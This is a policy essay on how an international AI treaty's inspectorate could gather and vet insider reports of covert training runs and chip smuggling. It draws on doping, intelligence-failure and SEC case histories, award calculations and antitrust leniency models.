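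The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) has experience with insiders who expose a state. In 2010, Vitaly Stepanov, who worked for Russia's anti-doping agency, began telling WADA about organized doping. His wife Yuliya, a runner who had taken part, later secretly recorded coaches and athletes. WADA believed it had no power to investigate inside Russia, and one of its investigators put the couple in touch with a German journalist. They left Russia before his documentary aired in December 2014. WADA then set up an independent commission, whose report led to the suspension of Russia's athletics team in November 2015. The Stepanovs had found a sympathetic official years earlier, but he couldn't send inspectors. A treaty channel would need an inspectorate with the power to follow up on the reports it receives.

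Grigory Rodchenkov ran Moscow's anti-doping laboratory and helped run the doping program. After the commission accused him of destroying samples, he resigned and flew to the United States. In May 2016 he told the *New York Times* how he and Russian security officers had swapped athletes' urine samples at the 2014 Winter Olympics. An independent investigator appointed by the agency confirmed the main points within about two months, partly from scratches on sample bottles that were supposed to be impossible to reopen. Rodchenkov has lived in hiding ever since. In 2017 the agency opened Speak Up, an online channel that accepts anonymous reports.

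The agency's record-keeping also put one of its own sources at risk. In August 2016 it said that someone had broken into Yuliya Stepanova's account in the database where athletes record their whereabouts for drug tests. Her family, then living at a secret address in the United States, moved again. An AI inspectorate could reduce this risk by not collecting sources' names and addresses, but then it couldn't arrange asylum for them. GlobaLeaks lets people start anonymously and identify themselves later, which seems right for a treaty channel too, because insiders could see how the inspectorate handled their first message before giving their names.

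## How would inspectors tell a true report from a false or planted one?

A channel that protects honest insiders also protects people who are mistaken or lying, so an inspectorate would have to sort through many reports to find the few worth an inspection. The whistleblower program at the SEC, the US securities regulator, suggests the scale of this work. In fiscal 2024 the SEC received about 24,980 tips, according to the law firm Phillips & Cohen, and made awards to 47 people, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024). Its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists about 27,000 tips and awards to 48 people.

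That is one award for about every 560 tips in 2025. The other 559 were not necessarily false, because the SEC makes an award only if a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, which can take years. Two people sent about 12,000 of the 2025 tips and over 14,000 the year before. Without their tips, the ratio for 2025 is about one in 310. An inspectorate could save a lot of work by grouping messages by sender, though that is harder if the senders are anonymous.

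AI is making false reports harder to spot. Under the False Claims Act, private individuals can sue on the US government's behalf over fraud against it and keep a share of the money. *With Data And AI, Whistleblowers Set Off An FCA Tidal Wave* (Bantz, 2026) reports that new suits rose from 980 in 2024 to 1,297 in 2025. Nearly half of the suits since 2024 came from outsiders who search public data for signs of fraud, often using AI. One lawyer told Bantz that complaints once a paragraph long now run to 10 or 20 pages with citations. Inspectors therefore can't take length and technical detail as signs that the writer has been inside a data center. Bloomberg Government's *SEC's Motives for AI Adoption Could Strengthen Market Oversight* suggests using AI to sort the SEC's leads. This would help with duplicates and irrelevant complaints, but less with a state that uses AI to write convincing lies.

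### Why people send false reports

Many false reports would probably be honest mistakes. An employee might correctly report seeing a large training run but wrongly conclude that it broke the treaty, because they didn't know the inspectorate had approved it. Inspectors should therefore record separately what a person saw, what they heard from others and what they concluded. Officials make this kind of mistake too. Bantz describes a company that received a subpoena because the government had misread data that made the company look unusual. The government accepted the company's explanation, which suggests that inspectors should ask for an explanation before sending a team.

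Beri and Baker found that grudges are common among genuine whistleblowers, so inspectors shouldn't dismiss a resentful source. They can ask for dates and machine numbers, which don't depend on what the source thinks of the managers.

Someone who wants a reward may send many guesses in the hope that one is right, even if the inspectorate pays only for confirmed reports. The SEC can permanently bar anyone who makes three or more frivolous award claims, and it barred five people in fiscal 2025.

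A rival state could plant a report to get inspectors into a competitor's data center, where one of them might pass on what they saw, or to embarrass the inspectorate with an inspection that finds nothing. Companies could do the same to each other. Schneier on Security's *AI and the SEC Whistleblower Program* warns that companies can use SEC tips against each other, since the SEC accepts tips from outsiders. The accused state could even plant reports about its own innocent sites, to use up inspections or teach inspectors to ignore the channel.

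Some planted reports would be true. An intelligence service that learned of a hidden site from a spy might send inspectors the address while posing as an anonymous employee, to protect the spy. Inspectors should therefore judge a report mainly by whether its facts are right. They still need to know where it came from, or they might count the same information twice.

### How much one report should count

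Suppose inspectors think there is a 5% chance that a site is breaking the treaty. If it is, they receive a credible report 30% of the time. If it isn't, they still receive one 3% of the time. Among 1,000 such sites, 50 would be violators, and 15 of those would produce a report. Of the 950 innocent sites, 28 or 29 would also produce one. The chance that a reported site is really a violator is therefore:

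**(0.05 × 0.30) ÷ (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.03) ≈ 34%**

A second independent report multiplies the odds by ten again. The table shows this and two ways planted reports could weaken the evidence.

| What inspectors have | Chance of a violation |
|---|---|
| No report yet | 5% |
| One credible report | 34% |
| Two independent reports | 84% |
| Two reports that both come from one planted source | 34% at most |
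| One report, after planted reports raise the false alarm rate from 3% to 10% | 14% |

If inspectors can't tell whether two reports are independent, they may have to trust the pair less than the first report alone. Suppose half of all false reports are planted, and whoever plants one always sends a second under another name. A second report would then follow about 52% of false reports but only 30% of true ones, so receiving one would lower the probability of a violation from 34% to about 23%.

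American intelligence agencies faced a similar problem in 2002 over documents that seemed to record an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger. The IAEA recognized them as forgeries as soon as it saw them. One document mentioned "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that date was a Friday. The CIA later concluded that its earlier reports about the purchase had come from the same forgeries, so the documents did not independently confirm those reports.

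Shared errors are probably the best clue that two reports have a single source. Two people who worked at a site should agree about where the loading dock is, but they are unlikely to invent the same door independently. Shared wording is probably a less reliable clue because AI can easily disguise it.

### Curveball

The best-known recent failure to check a source involved an Iraqi chemical engineer, called Curveball by American officials, who sought asylum in Germany. He told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories to hide them from inspectors. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the US Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports based on his claims. According to the reports, Iraq had several mobile units, one of them had been producing germ agents since 1997, and an accident in 1998 had killed 12 workers.

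In October 2002, American intelligence agencies declared with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, based largely on Curveball's account. Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claim about mobile laboratories to the UN Security Council on February 5, 2003. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, the two main official US investigations found that this claim rested mainly on Curveball.

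The laboratories didn't exist, and the agencies had skipped or ignored several checks that could have exposed the story:

- **Questioning the source.** The Germans refused to let American officials interview Curveball, saying that he spoke no English and would refuse to talk to Americans. An American who met him briefly in May 2000 for a medical check found that he spoke excellent English. The CIA didn't question him itself until March 2004.
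- **Testing his access.** The Defense Intelligence Agency left this to analysts, who could judge only whether the story was plausible. It was, because he described the equipment in detail and contractors showed that such a design would work. Nobody established that he had been where he said he was.
- **Comparing his story with satellite images.** In 2001 two foreign intelligence services noticed a wall across the route that the trailers supposedly took through one site. Analysts speculated that it was a temporary structure meant to deceive satellites.
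- **Finding independent sources.** Only three other people had mentioned mobile laboratories, with one report each. The Defense Intelligence Agency had declared one of them a fabricator in May 2002 but never withdrew his report, which reappeared in the October assessment and in Powell's speech. Another took back his statement in 2003.

Some CIA officers had doubts. In the fall of 2002, a representative of the German service warned one of them that Curveball might be a fabricator. How far up the warning went is still disputed. John McLaughlin, then the CIA's deputy director, insisted in a statement that he didn't know before the speech that the source was a likely fabricator.

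Agencies may also have added to the story as they passed it on. According to American reports, Curveball was present at a germ production run, but five senior German intelligence officials told Drogin and Goetz, who wrote about the case in the *Los Angeles Times*, that he never claimed to have made germ weapons or seen anyone else make them. The CIA did not request a transcript of the questions and his answers until January 2003. An inspectorate that receives a source's account through a government should insist on such a transcript.

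On February 8, three days after Powell's speech, UN inspectors visited the site and found the wall blocking the way. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq the next month, for reasons that went well beyond Curveball's claims. After the invasion, investigators learned that Curveball's employer had fired him in 1995, the year he said the project began, and that he had been abroad when the accident supposedly happened. The CIA withdrew his reports in May 2004 and suspected that he had lied to get asylum.

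The draft treaty also offers asylum, so it could attract similar stories. Inspectors could offer temporary refuge while they check a report, and let people stay if they told the truth as they knew it. Granting asylum only when a report is confirmed would punish honest people whose governments removed the evidence before inspectors could find it.

Analysts' prior beliefs probably mattered more than Curveball's skill as a liar. He told them what they already expected to hear, whereas they gave little weight to Hussein Kamel's correct statement that Iraq had destroyed its weapons. In SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors*, a former IAEA inspector recalls general agreement by 1998 that Iraq's weapons programs had ended, though a few questions remained. American agencies were less sure. But if they had started from a 1% chance that the programs were still active,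 one report of the strength assumed above would have raised it only to about 9%.

### Checking a report before anyone visits

An inspectorate could avoid most of these errors by following a fixed procedure:

1. **Test the person's access.** An inspector could ask which machines failed last month, or ask about a building that doesn't exist to see whether the source pretends to know it. This works through an anonymous inbox too.
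2. **Ask for facts that inspectors can check,** such as dates, serial numbers and the location of a power line, and ask how the source learned each one.
3. **Compare the answers with declarations and with chip, power and satellite data.** Staff who haven't dealt with the source should do this, so that they have less reason to defend the story.
4. **Ask the company for an explanation,** in a form that doesn't reveal which employee spoke. If the site may be hidden, inspectors should skip this step, because the question would be a warning.
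5. **Request an inspection** if the discrepancy remains.

The third step can be inconclusive. Take the earlier example of an engineer who reports suspicious traffic between 2,000 H100 chips at a site that only serves customers. In one week those chips provide 336,000 chip-hours. Baker and colleagues give a formula for how many of them the company's declared work explains:

**chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (top speed per hour × share of top speed achieved)**

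Suppose the company declared 3 × 10²³ operations for the week. An H100 can perform at most about 7.2 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. If the chips ran at half that speed, the declared work would take about 83,000 chip-hours. The other 253,000 chip-hours would be enough for a secret run of about 9 × 10²³ operations, just below the draft treaty's ban but far above the level at which a run needs approval.

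But serving customers often uses chips much less efficiently than training does. If the chips achieved only 12.5% of their top speed, the declared work would explain about 333,000 chip-hours, nearly all of the week's total. Baker and colleagues report that the figure can range from below 1% to around 90%. Inspectors could settle this by rerunning a sample of the declared work to measure its speed, or by checking whether the pattern of power use over the week fits that work.

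Even an imperfect check of the records helps. Suppose the records look wrong in 60% of real violations and 10% of innocent cases. If one report had put the chance of a violation at 34%, records that looked wrong would raise it to 76%, and records that looked right would lower it to 19%. Satellite images are most useful when they contradict a specific claim, as the wall did, while a picture of an ordinary warehouse is weak evidence.

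If a source turns out to be lying, the inspectorate should mark every earlier report from that source and tell everyone who received one. The Defense Intelligence Agency began attaching such notices electronically only after Curveball.

### How Article X would ration inspections

In the If Anyone Builds It version of the draft treaty, a division of the inspectorate analyzes reports. The Executive Council can then ask for more information, drop the matter or approve a challenge inspection by majority vote. A majority can also change the limit of 20 inspections per country each year.

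Suppose a country has 1,000 possible sites, the percentages above apply, and inspectors always find a violation if there is one. About 43 sites would produce at least one report, more than twice the inspection limit, so the inspectorate would have to choose among them. The table compares three rules for choosing.

| What the council requires | Sites inspected | Violations found | Fruitless visits |
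|---|---|---|---|
| One credible report | 20, chosen at random | about 7 | about 13 |
| Two independent reports | about 5 | 4 or 5 | about 1 |
| One report and records that don't match | about 12 | 9 | about 3 |

Checking the records first finds the most violations and leaves eight inspections for other cases. But it only works for sites that have records, so the council should probably save some inspections for reports of hidden sites.

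The limit protects states from harassment, but a state could exploit it by planting convincing reports about 20 of its own innocent sites. Its real violation would then be safe from inspection until the next year unless the council raised the limit.

Requiring a majority vote prevents one rival from forcing an inspection alone with a planted report, but governments may vote with their allies whatever the evidence. Under the chemical weapons treaty, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it, according to the OPCW's *Executive Council*. That council has 41 members, so an accused state would need 31 votes to block an inspection, whereas under Article X's rule it would only need to keep the other side from reaching 21. The chemical rule is better for catching violators, and since states have long left it unused, there is little sign that easy approval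 leads to abuse.

Speed also matters. The 24 hours that a state has to open a site begin only after the vote, and Article X sets no deadline for that vote. If the accused state or an ally sits on the council, the debate gives the accused state warning. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that has asked for clarification can request a special session of all members if its doubts remain after 60 days. That would be useful for an ambiguous declaration but far too slow for a six-day training run. The AI council could vote on urgent cases within hours, and see only the evidence about the site and nothing about the source.

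### Should false reports be a crime?

Article X protects people who provide "credible information" in good faith, so a liar would already lose the treaty's protection. States may want to add fines or prison terms. But a government might then treat every report that inspectors couldn't confirm as a lie. In that case, if violators removed the evidence before three in ten inspections, an honest insider would face a 30% chance of punishment for a true report.

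Such a penalty would also deter the wrong people, because the accused country's courts can reach an engineer who lives there but not a foreign intelligence officer who plants a report. Suppose the threat cut the chance of a report from 30% to 15% at violating sites and from 3% to 2% at innocent ones. Inspectors would receive reports of half as many violations, and the chance that a reported site was a violator would fall from 34% to 28%. If the chance of a report at innocent sites fell to 1% instead, the chance that a reported site was a violator would rise to 44%, but inspectors would still miss just as many violations.

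Any punishment should therefore require proof, such as a forged document, that the person knew the report was false. The inspectorate, not the accused state, should judge that proof. A report should count as "credible" if the person reasonably believed it when they made it. To address honest mistakes, Beri and Baker propose an office that advises people who are unsure whether they have reasonable grounds to report.

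An AI treaty would need a separate penalty for governments that plant reports. The chemical weapons treaty lets its council consider making a state pay for an inspection it requested abusively. An AI treaty could copy this, but a government that plants a report under an invented employee's name makes no formal request, so the inspectorate would first have to prove who sent the report.

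## Would cash rewards bring in more reports?

Cash awards would probably bring in more reports about companies that a regulator can fine. They would help less with a state's secret project, because there may be no fine to share and sudden wealth could expose the informant. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, which pays informants in several fields.

### How two American programs pay

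The SEC pays people who bring it facts or analysis of their own that it doesn't already have. They must come forward before the agency asks, and the information must lead to a successful case with penalties of more than $1 million. They receive between 10% and 30% of the money the SEC collects, with a larger share for more important information and for help during the investigation. In fiscal 2025 the agency cut eight awards because the person had waited too long, and four because the person had taken part in the wrongdoing or profited from it.

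Someone who reports through a lawyer can stay anonymous until they apply for the award, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC's Misuse of TCR System Has Consequences for SEC Whistleblowers*. An engineer on a secret project would need to stay anonymous for much longer.

By the end of fiscal 2023, the SEC had awarded almost $2 billion to nearly 400 whistleblowers, and awards over the next two years brought the total to about $2.3 billion. Yearly awards fell from $600 million in 2023 to $255 million in 2024 and $60 million in 2025, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*. The drop is less alarming than it looks because a single $279 million award, mentioned by the law firm Cohen Milstein, made up almost half of the 2023 figure. Outten & Golden, another law firm, notes that the SEC paid out $171 million in fiscal 2025,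 mostly for awards made in earlier years.

Complaints about delay are better founded. *Grassley, Warren Seek to Strengthen SEC Whistleblower Program*, from Sen. Chuck Grassley's office, describes a backlog of claims that once stretched for years, though it says the SEC has recently improved. Grassley's bill would require a first decision within about a year of the deadline for claiming an award, according to the National Law Review. Even a successful claim may bring no money. In September 2025 the SEC approved an award to someone who had identified key witnesses and documents, but paid nothing because it hadn't collected any of the penalty. In February 2026 it denied another person's claim because its staff had never read the tip.

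In October 2026 the Justice Department announced a newer program with $25 million in awards for reports of health care fraud and fraud in government programs. It plans to pay a sizable part of each award much sooner, as Viviani (2026) reports in *New $25 million whistleblower program promises big payouts sooner, DOJ says*. A treaty inspectorate could similarly pay a first installment as soon as inspectors confirm a violation, without waiting for anyone to collect a fine.

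Under the False Claims Act, the insider starts the case by suing on the government's behalf. The court keeps the lawsuit secret for at least 60 days while the Justice Department decides whether to take over. If it takes over, the insider usually gets 15–25% of the money recovered. If it declines, the insider can continue alone and keep 25–30%. The department can still ask the judge to dismiss the suit, but it can't ignore the tip.

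The right to sue would appeal to insiders who doubt that anyone would act on a report, a common doubt among the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied. It could also let a case go ahead when a government wanted to protect its own company. But it requires a court with power over the violator. Congress could let American engineers sue American labs for breaking a treaty, but Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, and no international court could make either government pay.

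### Do awards produce useful reports?

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales traced who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%). In health care, where the government pays many of the bills and insiders can often sue under the False Claims Act, employees exposed 41% of cases, compared with 14% in other industries.

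This gap is probably the best evidence from real cases that money matters. But health care differs in other ways too, such as having billing staff who handle the evidence of fraud every day. The percentages are also shares of the frauds that came to light, so they don't show how likely any one employee was to report fraud.

Suppose, as a rough guide, that awards tripled the chance that a person who knew of a violation at a covert AI project would report it, from 0.1% to 0.3% a year. If 300 people knew, the chance of at least one report in two years would rise from 45% to 84%. If only 20 knew, it would rise from 4% to 11%. Awards would therefore add much more if ordinary staff also knew what the treaty bans, because more of them would recognize a violation.

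A second study, *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018), compared American accounting cases from 1978 to 2012 with and without an employee whistleblower. Cases with a whistleblower ended in larger penalties and longer prison sentences, and regulators opened proceedings sooner. That speed would matter in investigating a training run that takes months. But employees may be more likely to report the worst frauds, which would draw heavy penalties anyway. Most of the cases also came before the SEC's award program, so they are better evidence that insiders help investigators than that cash rewards bring in more reports.

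Laboratory experiments can separate the effect of money from other influences. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, put volunteers in imaginary firms where breaking the law benefited the firm and harmed the public. Volunteers reported more often when offered a reward, and the reward did little to weaken their concern about what others would think of them. Beri and Baker cite a 2023 review of such experiments by Wallmeier, which also finds that rewards make people more likely to report. However, the participants risked only small sums, and none risked prison.

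### Can money weaken conscience?

Psychologists and economists have long worried that payment can "crowd out" moral motives. An engineer who would report a dangerous training run because it's right might feel that taking money made it seem like selling information, or expect colleagues to see it that way. Wallmeier's review found conflicting evidence on whether this happens. Feldman and Lobel (*The Incentives Matrix*, 2010) surveyed over 2,000 employees about hypothetical wrongdoing and found that offering a reward reduced reporting in some cases.

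The answer may depend on who the insiders are. A 2009 paper by Heyes and Kapur showed that the best policy changes with whistleblowers' motives. Many AI researchers have strong views about the dangers of their work, as the signatories of the 2024 open letter did. A freight clerk who sees 500 chips go to the wrong address may have no view on AI, so a cash reward would have less moral motivation to weaken.

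Beri and Baker conclude that the benefits of rewards outweigh the drawbacks. Money may have been the only motive in just one of their 30 cases, that of Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme. But few of the 30 could have received a reward, so the cases are weak evidence of what larger and more widely available awards would do. Their conclusion seems right for suppliers and data center staff and less certain for researchers. A small award might be the worst choice for researchers, because it could make reporting look mercenary without making up for what they stand to lose. An inspectorate could reduce this risk by letting people refuse the money or give it to charity.

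### How large would an award have to be?

In *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (2016), Yehonatan Givati tries to work out the best award mathematically. As Beri and Baker summarize it, the award should rise with the expected gain from breaking the law and with the whistleblower's personal cost of reporting. Beri and Baker argue that this gain and cost are both unusually high in AI, and suggest paying whistleblowers a larger share of the penalties than the SEC's 10–30%, unless the penalties are very large.

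The award also has to stay below the penalty. If a company paid a $10 million penalty for a violation and the employee who reported it collected a $12 million award, the two could plan the violation together and share the extra $2 million.

For an insider who cares only about money, reporting is worthwhile when:

**award × chance that the report is confirmed ≥ possible loss × chance of losing it**

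Suppose an engineer has $5 million in pay and equity at stake, roughly nine years of median pay for an Anthropic engineer. If reporting carries a 60% chance of losing it, the expected loss is $3 million. If the award is paid only when inspectors confirm the report, and there is a 30% chance they will, the award must be at least $10 million to cover that loss. The penalty must then be at least $33 million if the award is 30% of it, or $100 million if the award is 10%. The table shows the effect of changing one of these assumptions at a time.

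| Insider | Possible loss | Chance of losing it | Chance of confirmation | Award needed | Penalty needed (at 30% / at 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | $5 million | 60% | 30% | $10 million | $33 million / $100 million |
| Engineer with better protection | $5 million | 20% | 30% | $3.3 million | $11 million / $33 million |
| Engineer with better inspectors | $5 million | 60% | 60% | $5 million | $17 million / $50 million |
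| Star researcher | $100 million | 60% | 30% | $200 million | $667 million / $2 billion |
| Warehouse clerk | $200,000 | 60% | 30% | $400,000 | $1.3 million / $4 million |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, claimed in 2025 that Meta had offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. No realistic award would make up for losing that much, so an inspectorate would have to rely on the consciences of such star researchers. Most existing penalties are too small to fund an award that would compensate even an ordinary engineer. California's SB 53, for example, caps its civil penalty at $1 million per violation, which would support an award of at most $300,000. By comparison, the average SEC award in fiscal 2025 was about $1.25 million.

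This calculation leaves out conscience, which lowers the award needed to get the engineer to report. If doing the right thing is worth $2 million to the engineer, an award of $3.3 million is enough. Delay raises the award needed, because at a discount rate of 10% a year, an award paid after five years has to be about $16 million to be worth $10 million today.

Fear of a large loss raises the required award much more. Suppose the engineer has $6 million, including future earnings, and halving that wealth would hurt as much as doubling it would help, whatever its size. With the same odds, the award would have to be about $71 million, because a 30% chance of receiving it has to make up for a 60% chance of losing almost everything.

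Insuring the engineer would be much cheaper. If a fund promised to replace the $5 million whenever someone who reported in good faith lost it through retaliation, the average cost would be $3 million per engineer, compared with about $21 million for the $71 million award. Insurance also gives people little reason to invent reports, since it only restores what they had, although someone about to be fired might file a report to claim that the firing was retaliation. A sensible program would combine insurance with a modest award, though neither can make up for years in prison.

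### Awards for reporting smuggled chips

Awards are better suited to chip smuggling than to any other violation. Many of the witnesses earn far less than AI engineers, the evidence reveals no secrets about models, and the fines can be large. The United States already has export controls on AI chips, so it could start paying for these reports before any treaty exists.

The main proposal is the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill by Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner. It would have the Commerce Department pay people who report export violations 10–30% of any fine it collects. The Senate-passed text in congress.wiki's *Record* (2026) would make foreigners eligible and allow anonymous reports through a lawyer, though the department could require a name before paying. Officials would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and would have to start a formal investigation if it was.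 Unlike the SEC's program, this version sets no minimum fine for a reward.

Awards could be very large. *Issue Brief*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that supports the bill, describes how the Chinese company Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2.9 million AI chip dies from the chipmaker TSMC. A die is the piece of silicon that does a chip's computing. TSMC may face a $1 billion fine, which could have meant an award of up to $300 million. According to Lawfare, the violation was discovered only after an outside research firm examined a Huawei chip and recognized TSMC's work, and by then millions of chips had reached China. An insider's report might have stopped the shipments sooner.

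Typical sums are much smaller. IAPS reports that the department's export penalties have had a median annual total of $29 million since 2011. In such a year, even the maximum 30% award would come to only $8.7 million for all whistleblowers combined. This is less than the engineer in the table needs, but enough for about 21 warehouse clerks.

Some people report smuggling without a reward. In March 2025, after an anonymous tip, Singapore arrested three people over the alleged smuggling of $390 million worth of AI servers. Since American export fines can reach twice the value of a transaction, a similar case under the bill could in theory earn a whistleblower $234 million. But smugglers often work through small resellers in places like Singapore and Malaysia, which may be unable to pay such a fine or may be beyond the reach of American officials. IAPS acknowledges that potential whistleblowers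 have little financial reason to report these companies.

Two of the bill's terms could discourage useful reports. People who report jointly must split one award equally, so each has a reason to report without telling a colleague. Investigators would lose the benefit of witnesses who agree. The bill also lets the department share information that could identify a whistleblower with foreign law enforcement if it is satisfied with their promises to keep it confidential. A clerk in a country whose officials take bribes from smugglers might therefore stay silent.

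FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that fights money laundering, already runs an award program that can cover smuggling connected to money laundering or sanctions evasion. It pays only if the Treasury or the Justice Department takes action, so a tip that leads only to a Commerce Department fine earns no award.

The Senate passed the award bill without objection on May 20, 2026, but the House had not voted on it by early December. wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* lists the Senate bill as waiting at the House desk and reports that a House committee approved a companion bill 43 to 1 in April. The annual defense bill looked like the best chance of passing it before the current Congress ends in January 2027. But the three chip bills that leaders agreed in early December to attach to the defense bill don't include the award bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to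 China* (Faisal, 2026). One of the three would require companies to track chips they ship abroad, so Congress is close to requiring more data about chips without rewarding people who report that the data is false.

### Who pays when the violator is a state?

A government that runs a secret training project won't fine itself. If it also refuses to pay a penalty to anyone else, a whistleblower promised 30% of the penalty would get nothing. Under a treaty, the award money would have to come from another source.

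The parties could pay into a common fund every year. Five awards of $10 million would cost $50 million, about the price of 2,000 H100 chips at $25,000 each. The governments involved could easily afford that. The inspectorate should hold the money in advance and pay automatically once inspectors confirm a violation. Otherwise the accused government could hold back its contribution or get its allies on the council to block the award.

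A common fund, though, removes a safeguard against staged violations. IAPS argues that people are very unlikely to stage export violations for the reward, because the award comes out of the wrongdoer's fine. With a common fund, a government could leave 20 unregistered chips in a warehouse (MIRI's draft allows 16), tell an employee to report them, and take a share of $10 million that came mostly from other countries. The inspectorate could prevent this by paying little for minor violations and adding each award to the violating state's next contribution.

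Posted bonds would keep awards tied to penalties. Each state would deposit, say, $1 billion with a neutral bank and lose $100 million of it for a serious violation. The insider who reported it would get $10 million to $30 million, and the violator couldn't refuse to pay because it would already have handed over the money. The rest should go to the inspectorate. If it went to the other parties, they would have a reason to plant reports.

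It would be hard to persuade states to post bonds. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, so China would worry about where the money was held and who could seize it. Iraq is a partial precedent. Its oil revenue paid for UN weapons inspectors under the oil-for-food program, but Iraq had lost a war and the Security Council controlled its exports. Bonds are more realistic for companies. A government could require one from every licensed data center and use it to pay for reports even if the firm later went bankrupt or moved its money abroad.

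The third possibility is for one government to pay. Rewards for Justice, a US State Department program that began in 1984, has paid more than $250 million to over 125 people, mostly for help against terrorism. The US government funds the rewards, so they don't depend on a fine. The program also offers up to $5 million for information that disrupts the money laundering and sanctions evasion behind North Korea's weapons programs. In 2024 it offered up to $15 million for information about four Chinese nationals accused of supplying American electronics to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. A reward of $15 million would cover the engineer's $10 million. The program can also move informants to safety, and it accepts tips through Tor.

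The United States could add secret AI projects to this list without waiting for a treaty. But the awards are discretionary, and informants can't go to court if the State Department refuses to pay. More importantly, the program has no reason to pay for reports of American violations. A Chinese engineer who took its money would look like a paid agent of a rival and could face the death penalty under China's laws on state secrets. An award from an international fund would be easier to defend, especially if the fund had also paid for reports about American labs.

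The violating state can also offer rewards. Under rules from 2022, China pays citizens who report threats to national security, with more than 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) for the most valuable tips. A colleague who noticed the engineer's strange questions could earn money by reporting the engineer, at much less risk than whistleblowing. A larger reward from the inspectorate wouldn't help, because the colleague may know only that the engineer is behaving oddly and have no evidence of a violation to give inspectors.

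Even a generous award could be useless to an insider who can't leave the country. A $10 million deposit in a Beijing bank account would attract the attention of the security services. The inspectorate could hold the money abroad under a code instead of a name and release it when the insider leaves the country. It could also let the insider name someone else to receive it, so that a spouse or child already living abroad would have something to live on if the insider went to prison.

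## Could leniency for the first to confess break up a covert project?

Leniency could help break up a covert project that several companies share, but it would probably do little against one that a single government controls. Leniency lets the first participant who confesses and hands over evidence escape punishment, whereas cash awards are mainly for people who took no part in a violation. Competition authorities use it against cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree to fix prices or divide up customers. The people with the best evidence of a cartel usually can't report it without admitting their own part, and the same would be true of a covert AI project.

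### How antitrust leniency works

The US Justice Department started its program in 1978. Prosecutors could still refuse amnesty to a company that had confessed, so confessing was a gamble. The program drew few applications and didn't expose a single international cartel, according to Hammond (2000), in *Lessons Common To Detecting And Deterring Cartel Activity*, a speech by the official who then ran the department's criminal antitrust enforcement. In August 1993 the department changed three rules:

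- Amnesty became automatic for the first company to confess before an investigation began, if it met the program's conditions.
- A company could also seek amnesty after an investigation had begun.
- Automatic amnesty now covered the company's directors, officers and employees too, if they came forward with it and cooperated.

Hammond (2002) reports in *Status Report* that leniency applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. Hammond thinks certainty mattered most, because companies confess only if they can predict how prosecutors will treat them. Prosecutors had to grant leniency to some companies they would much rather have prosecuted.

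Only the first company to confess gets amnesty, and some have missed it by a few hours. In a cartel that sold graphite electrodes, the first paid no fine, the second $32.5 million, the third $110 million and the fourth $135 million. American fines also depend on a company's sales, so the differences don't reflect speed alone.

The new rules may not explain all of the extra confessions, because fines also rose over the same period. In 1993 the largest American antitrust fine on record was under $3 million. By 2000 the Swiss company Hoffmann-La Roche had agreed to pay $500 million for its part in a worldwide vitamin cartel.

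When Hoffmann-La Roche pleaded guilty in a citric acid case in 1997, prosecutors told it that they were also investigating vitamins and invited it to cooperate. Its executives denied everything and went on leading the vitamin cartel. The French company Rhône-Poulenc confessed and paid no fine.

The EU has had a leniency program for cartels since 1996. According to the European Commission's *Leniency* page, the first company to reveal a cartel pays no fine. Companies that confess after the investigation starts can still get a reduced fine if their evidence adds something significant. The first of them gets 30–50% off, the next 20–30%, and the rest up to 20%.

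### When it pays to confess

Suppose two companies share a forbidden training project. Each gains 30 by staying silent and keeps that gain even if inspectors later fine it 100. If neither confesses, inspectors have a 10% chance of discovering the project. A company that confesses pays no fine but gives up the 30, so it ends with zero.

If its partner also stays silent, a silent company can expect 30 − 10% × 100 = 20. If its partner confesses, it ends with 30 − 100 = −70. Let q be the chance that the partner confesses. Silence is then worth:

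**20 × (1 − q) − 70 × q = 20 − 90q**

When q is more than 20 ÷ 90, or about 22%, this falls below zero and the company does better to confess. Without leniency, it would pay the fine if it confessed, so it would stay silent however little it trusted its partner. But partners who trust each other completely will stay silent even with leniency, because silence earns them 20 and confessing earns zero.

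Small doubts can be enough to make both companies confess. Suppose each company sees a 15% chance that the other will confess for its own reasons, perhaps because a new chief executive wants a clean start. An ordinary company would confess only if the risk were above 22%, so this isn't enough. But suppose there is another 10% chance that the partner gains only 20 from the project. A partner that gains so little would confess at any risk above 11%, so the 15% is enough to make it confess. The total chance that the partner confesses is now 25%, so an ordinary company should confess too, even though neither company has learned anything new about the other.

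Trust is harder with more partners. Hammond imagines an emergency meeting of five cartel members where one seat is empty and the others wonder whether the missing member has gone to the authorities. With five partners, each has to worry about four others. If each of those four has about a 6% chance of confessing, the chance that at least one of them will is enough to pass the 22% level.

The table shows how the level changes with the fine and the chance of discovery.

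| Chance of discovery without a confession | Fine | Confess if the partner's chance of confessing is above |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 22% |
| 0% | 100 | 30% |
| 20% | 100 | 13% |
| 5% | 200 | 11% |
| 20% | 50 | 50% |

A 5% chance of a fine of 200 and a 20% chance of a fine of 50 both cost a company 10 on average. But the larger fine makes partners much more nervous, because if one of them confesses, the others are certain to pay it.

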